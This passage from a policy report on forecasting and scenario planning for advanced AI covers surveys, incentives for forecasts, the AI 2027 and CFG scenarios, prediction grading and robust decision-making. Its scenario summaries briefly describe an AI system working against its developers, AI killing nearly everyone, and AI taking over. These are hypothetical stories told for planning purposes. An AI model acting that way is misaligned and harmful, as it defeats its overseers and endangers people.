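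The result also depends on the economists expecting rapid AI to have modest effects. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid AI between about 7% and 20%. If rapid AI adds 0.8 percentage points to growth, as the median economist expected for 2030, moving from 7% to 20% changes expected growth by only a tenth of a point. If rapid AI raised growth to 30%, the same move would change it by more than three points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about people who expect explosive growth, few of whom were in this sample.

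A separate panel of AI experts gave the rapid level a higher probability in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were much the same. This is further evidence that the economic disagreement won't disappear just because people agree that AI is advancing quickly.

Karger and colleagues also estimated that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. They compared the economists' median forecasts of the participation rate, 55.0% given rapid progress and 59.2% given slow progress, and applied the difference to today's adult population. They caution in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from those with slow progress in other ways too. The figure is therefore the loss economists expect if AI progresses rapidly, and rapid progress may not cause all of it.

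### Adding institutions to the questions

Some of the remaining disagreement may be about institutions. Economists mentioned political instability, social unrest and government policy in their written reasons, but Karger and colleagues did not ask how likely particular institutions were to last at each level of AI progress. They asked separately about the effects of six policies, including a universal basic income, and told participants to ignore the political conditions under which a government might adopt them.

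The nearest equivalent in the main survey by McCaslin and colleagues was the indicator about declining charity, honesty in government and democracy. Superforecasters gave it a 31% chance by 2050 and experts 43%, but neither group thought it would change the risk of extinction much. These forecasts are little evidence of how institutional decline would affect wages or wealth. The question also covered several kinds of decline, and a fall in American charitable giving could resolve it "yes" even if every constitution survived.

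Neither survey therefore supplies all the institutional probabilities that the total-probability formula needs. A new survey could ask for them in three steps:

1. How likely is each level of AI progress by 2030?
2. At each level, how likely is the United States to hold every scheduled federal election until 2045, with the winners taking office?
3. For each combination of AI progress and elections, how likely is the richest tenth to hold more than 80% of wealth in 2050?

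The table uses the economists' rounded probabilities for AI progress. All the other figures are invented.

| AI progress | Probability | Elections continue | Over 80% of wealth if they continue | Over 80% if they don't | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 95% | 20% | 30% | 20.5% |
| Moderate | 47% | 90% | 30% | 40% | 31% |
| Rapid | 14% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 59% |

Weighting the last column by the probability of each level gives 31% overall. Assuming that elections continue in every case changes this only slightly, to 29%. Under rapid progress, the case that worries people most, the same assumption gives 50% when the correct figure is 59%. People who check only the overall forecast can therefore miss a serious error in that case.

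Researchers could also repeat the variance calculation with institutions included, by fixing both AI progress and whether elections continue. If most of the disagreement disappeared, economists could focus on political stability instead of wages. If most of it remained, the dispute would be about economics.

### Rewarding forecasts for 2050 or 2100

Few people will work hard today for a reward in 2050. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 24 years is worth about $31 now. If the organisation making the promise has a 1% chance of failing each year, the promise is worth about $24. With the same interest rate and risk, a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth about $1.30. Karger and colleagues avoided the wait by paying experts $100 an hour and offering prizes for the best explanations, but this rewards effort and clear reasoning whether or not the forecasts prove accurate.

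A reader of *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, asked how anyone could run a market on events 50 or 100 years away. Wrong prices may persist in such a market. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 in 2050 if some event happens, and a trader thinks the event is 60% likely. The trader can expect 60 cents back, but 50 cents invested at 5% a year would grow to $1.61 by then. Organisers could invest the stakes on the traders' behalf and pay winners the proceeds. That removes the cost of waiting, but only if the exchange, the investments and the courts that enforce the contract all last until 2050.

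Another problem is that the body that resolves the question may disappear. In the invented survey, the United States might stop publishing reliable wealth data if elections ended, and organisers would then have to void the question. Forecasts would be scored only in worlds where elections had continued, so a forecaster whose real estimate under rapid progress was 59% would get the best expected score by answering 50%. The voiding rule would bring back the continuity assumption that the survey was meant to test.

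Organisers can reduce this distortion by naming substitutes in advance, such as a foreign statistical agency or a panel of historians, and by asking separately whether the official data will still exist. They can't do much about the most extreme outcomes. For example, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites forecasts on McCaslin and colleagues' ultimate question in a series that runs until July 2100, but anyone who correctly predicts that fewer than 5,000 people will be left is unlikely to collect a reward.

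Researchers have proposed rewarding forecasters sooner by scoring their predictions about indicators that resolve by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest also checking then whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. This check would test whether forecasters can predict their own changes of opinion, but not whether the indicator is connected to the distant outcome. The institute's earlier tournament found no correlation between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

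*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgments, so organisers can pay them without waiting for the outcome. If the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers may be to think hard about the question. But the method can reward a shared mistake. If every forecaster privately gives an institution a 30% chance of failing but expects the others to say 10%, each has a reason to say 10%.

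Self-resolving markets also pay traders without waiting for the outcome, by comparing their forecasts with those of other traders. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets reward honesty only if the participants share a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Forecasters of transformative AI don't appear to meet this condition. McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters and worried experts had debated AI risk at length before the main survey, but their average estimates of extinction risk were still 0.25% and 17%, respectively.

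## Scenarios, and planning without a reliable forecast

Forecasters' estimates of AI risk can differ almost seventyfold, so a government can't wait for forecasters to agree on a probability before it prepares. Many planners use scenarios instead, and ask how their policies would work in several possible futures. Herman Kahn, a military strategist at RAND, popularised the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell began using it around 1970.

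### How planners build scenarios

Planners usually start by choosing drivers, the uncertain factors that matter most to the outcome. They combine different values of these drivers, drop the combinations that make no sense, and describe how events could lead from the present to each remaining future.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a set of AI scenarios this way and finished it in April 2025. It listed 25 drivers and kept nine that were fairly independent of each other. These included whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree to binding limits on the most powerful models. Each driver could be true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The team dropped every case with a US–Chinese AI arms race but no automated AI research,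 because it thought governments were unlikely to race for slower AI. That rule alone removes 128 combinations. The team grouped the rest into about ten stories, wrote them year by year and revised them with advice from 20 experts.

The share of such scenarios that end badly does not show how likely a bad ending is. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models do no great harm because misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because harmless futures were improbable. It considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

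*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a single story. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in the same way to 2026. Each year was his best guess at what would follow from the year before, so the story resembles a forecast, but he expected the real world to depart from it quickly. He and four co-authors used much the same method for AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario about superintelligence.

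Writing a scenario step by step can raise questions that nobody would think to put in a survey. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo told Collier (2026) that he did not wonder what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings until millions of people in his story were asking them.

### Why detail makes a story less probable

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding an eleventh step with the same chance lowers it to about 9%.

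Added detail can nevertheless make a story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though the powers could also suspend relations without an invasion. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break. In the same way, "AI destroys millions of jobs, voters elect a populist and the state seizes the AI companies" may sound more likely than "the state seizes the AI companies".

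A scenario's ending may be much more likely than the particular path that leads to it. If 20 mutually exclusive paths each have a 1% chance and all lead to the seizure of AI companies, together they give the seizure a 20% chance. Critics who dismiss the ending of AI 2027 because the story has so many steps have therefore shown little about the ending. The same is true of defenders who cite how well the steps fit together.

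Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts the trade-off between detail and likelihood. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. Vaguer claims would have been more likely to be true but less useful as hypotheses.

### What the scenarios assume about institutions

In AI 2027, China's government centralizes the country's AI research and steals a leading American model. The United States leaves its top company in private hands but works increasingly closely with it. After a leak reveals that the company's newest system may be working against its developers, a small committee of officials and company leaders decides whether to slow down. If they continue to race, AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. If they slow down, the United States holds its 2028 election as usual, and an AI-assisted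 coup later brings democracy to China.

In AI 2027, people lose jobs and protest, but the public has little say in the main decision and courts play almost no part. In the slower ending, the American constitution formally remains in force, but a committee makes choices that would normally belong to legislators and judges.

CFG's *The future of AI* gives states a much larger role. In one ending, a group breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model in December 2027, and a wave of cybercrime follows. By the middle of 2028, the United States, the European Union and China have passed matching laws against publishing large models, and the EU has turned its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. The EU's real AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Legislatures can move faster in a crisis, as the US Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act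 within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Still, matching laws from three rival powers in about half a year would require unusually capable institutions. In another ending, a few companies control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them.

None of CFG's nine drivers concerns courts, elections or property law. The team considered public backlash, defined as more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to shut AI progress down. It left this out because it expected backlash to work mainly through other drivers, such as an international agreement. It also left out job loss, which it thought would largely follow from what AI could do. These omissions suit a study of AI development better than a study of social order, because backlash and unemployment are among the main ways a break in that order could start.

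CFG notes that the British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 used the same method of combining drivers. In one, businesses automate quickly and the public turns against AI. In another, so many groups, including authoritarian states, run AI systems that the authorities struggle to keep up. In a third, AI disappoints its users. Parliament, regulators and courts still operate in these scenarios, though they may be overworked.

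All three sets describe changes in technology in more detail than changes in institutions, so each partly assumes that institutions will last. Planners could reduce this assumption with little effort by adding one driver, such as whether governments still obey rulings against them. That would double CFG's 512 combinations to 1,024, but many of the new ones would be easy to discard.

### How the 2021 story turned out

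Most of Kokotajlo's 2021 story can now be checked. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its claims about the first three years.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The totals here are sums of the yearly figures and differ slightly from those in the evaluation. The share of wrong claims rose from 11% for 2022 to 31% for 2024.

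Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the technology. He expected developers in 2025 to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026, hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and no visible effect yet on world economic growth. He told Collier that the number of users had in fact reached billions.

Some of Kokotajlo's technical dates were wrong. He expected AI to begin beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of that scenario, points out that this happened in 2022. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them were late.

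He did worse on politics. In *What 2026 looks like*, AI propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into four territories by 2026, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay inside one of them. Western governments are close to paralysed, and people call it a miracle that the United States has avoided civil war. The story also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won that election.

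Kokotajlo told Collier that his forecast about propaganda had basically been wrong. He had assumed that technology companies would keep favouring the left in moderating posts, and that the right would build its own internet in response. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others supported Trump. His reasoning about what AI could do was mostly sound, but he had extrapolated a political trend that soon reversed. He added that AI propaganda might have a larger effect than it appears to, because the people who run such campaigns don't publish their results. Political forecasts are therefore harder to check, as well as harder to get right, than forecasts of what AI can do.

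The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has a similar record. According to its *Predictions* page, 69 graded forecasts since 2018 scored 57%, counting partial successes as half. An analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions found that its forecasts were more accurate about the technology and the companies building it than about dealmakers and governments. Its writers graded their own forecasts, but that would not obviously favour one kind over another.

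Kokotajlo's story is famous partly because so much of it came true, so a fair test would have to include every AI scenario from 2021, even the forgotten ones. The story also ends before the most drastic events he had in mind. He later wrote that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He succeeded in forecasting years when most institutions kept working, which is only weak evidence of how well he would forecast what happens after they fail.

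### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo's team has also graded its own early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The table lists some of them.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
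| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. At 65% of the pace, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the team also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, its estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

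The low score on SWE-bench may partly reflect a bad test. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 of the set's 500 problems. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those it audited, or about 82, were flawed. Their tests rejected correct solutions, so a score of 85% would have been hard to reach by solving the problems correctly.

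In the scenario, the leading company has annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters relayed a report that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are right, revenue is again higher than in the scenario and valuation is lower.

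Nearly all the graded claims are technical or commercial. The main political events of AI 2027, including China's takeover of its AI companies and the American committee's vote, come in 2026 and 2027, after the period graded. A planner therefore can't use the 65% figure to judge how fast governments or publics will change. Claims about whether an AI shares its developers' aims are also hard to grade. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes properly wrong.

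Critics object that scenarios can't be refuted, since writers who gave no probability can always answer that they never called the story likely. Measuring pace makes refutation even easier to avoid, because slow progress can count as the same story running late. The AI Futures Project also checks whether events are heading in a different direction altogether, but its grading doesn't specify what would count as a different direction.

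Writers can answer much of the objection by naming, in advance, a few events and dates, and saying they will abandon the scenario if those events don't happen on time. They could use the indicators in a conditional tree for this. Planners can also reply that they use a scenario to find weaknesses in a plan, and that it can fail to do so whether or not it comes true. Shell's planners credited their scenarios with preparing the company for the 1973 oil shock. But they were judging their own work, and a proper test would compare companies that used scenarios with similar ones that didn't.

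### Triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to plan while forecasts of advanced AI are not yet reliable. They separate policies that are useful whenever it arrives, such as training officials to evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only if it arrives at a certain time. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it arrives soon, and waiting to help displaced workers makes sense only if it doesn't. For policies that depend on timing, governments should decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

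The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting of this RAND report, working from the lead researcher's outlines. Human reviewers found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and the team then checked every citation. The advice about triggers rests more on argument than on citations, so readers can judge it for themselves.

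The report gives two examples of triggers for revising scenarios that assume slow progress: AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are hard to observe. Even a two-week project takes a person about 80 hours, five times as long as the longest tasks METR can reliably measure. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and leading a task may not mean substantially automating it.

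Sarma and colleagues advise that a tripwire should start a review rather than set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone has changed policy much. A threshold is hard to specify beforehand, people dispute its meaning when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances.

Different policies should also respond to different kinds of evidence. A model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a risk as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to demonstrated capability. Help for workers can follow observed job losses, but only if the government has already built the means to deliver it. If a new benefit system takes three years to set up and mass unemployment takes one year to develop, a government that starts work when unemployment begins to rise would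 finish two years too late.

The report's five groups of indicators cover AI's abilities, its use in research, its economic effects and investment in it. None measures the condition of institutions. A planner worried that institutions are eroding could add indicators that do, such as how often the government obeys court rulings against it, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or whether scheduled elections are delayed.

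### Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a more formal approach, robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), also published by RAND. Planners look for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, instead of the best policy for one forecast. They use a computer model to test each candidate policy against hundreds or thousands of futures and find the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy to reduce those failures and test it again.

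A small example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A government wants people to keep a decent living standard as AI spreads. It could tax AI profits each year and pay the money out, give every citizen shares in AI companies now, or pay towns to keep reserves of food, fuel and medicine. The table scores each policy from 0 to 100 for futures in which institutions continue, erode or break down. The expected values use probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for these futures, respectively.

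| Policy | Continuity | Erosion | Breakdown | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax and payments | 100 | 30 | 0 | 76 | 40 |
| Shares for citizens | 80 | 60 | 10 | 69 | 30 |
| Local reserves | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The yearly tax scores 0 in a breakdown, where reserves would have scored 40, so its largest regret is 40. A planner who maximises expected value picks the tax, while one who minimises the largest regret picks the shares, because their score is never far below the best available.

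The planner can also work out which disagreements affect the decision. If erosion stays twice as likely as breakdown, the tax has the higher expected value as long as the chance of continuity is above about 54%. Two officials who put that chance at 60% and 90% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose the tax. They would need to settle it if their estimates were 50% and 60%, because only the second official should then choose the tax.

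Critics reply that robustness only hides the probabilities in the choice of futures, so whoever chooses the futures can decide the result. Suppose someone adds a long civil war, in which reserves score 70 and the other policies score nothing. The largest regret is now 70 for the tax and for the shares, but still 60 for the reserves. Minimising regret therefore favours the reserves, even if everyone thinks the chance of such a war is one in a million.

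This is a serious objection to using the regret rule alone. Defenders of robust decision-making can answer that they use probabilities at the end, after the analysis has found where each policy fails. In the example, the reserves would have the highest expected value only if the chance of civil war were above about 34%, assuming the other three futures kept their relative odds. Few people would put it that high, so the planner can reject the reserves and explain why.

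Lempert, Popper and Bankes also favoured policies that adapt. The government could start with the tax and switch to giving out shares if it began to ignore court rulings. Suppose this policy scores 95 under continuity, 55 under erosion and 5 in a breakdown. Its expected value is 78 and its largest regret is 35, so it does better than the tax on both measures. But those scores are only right if a government already ignoring its courts would still hand over the shares. Placing the shares with independent trustees beforehand, with orders to release them if the government begins to ignore court rulings, would make the switch less dependent on the government, though the trustees would still need someone to enforce their claim.
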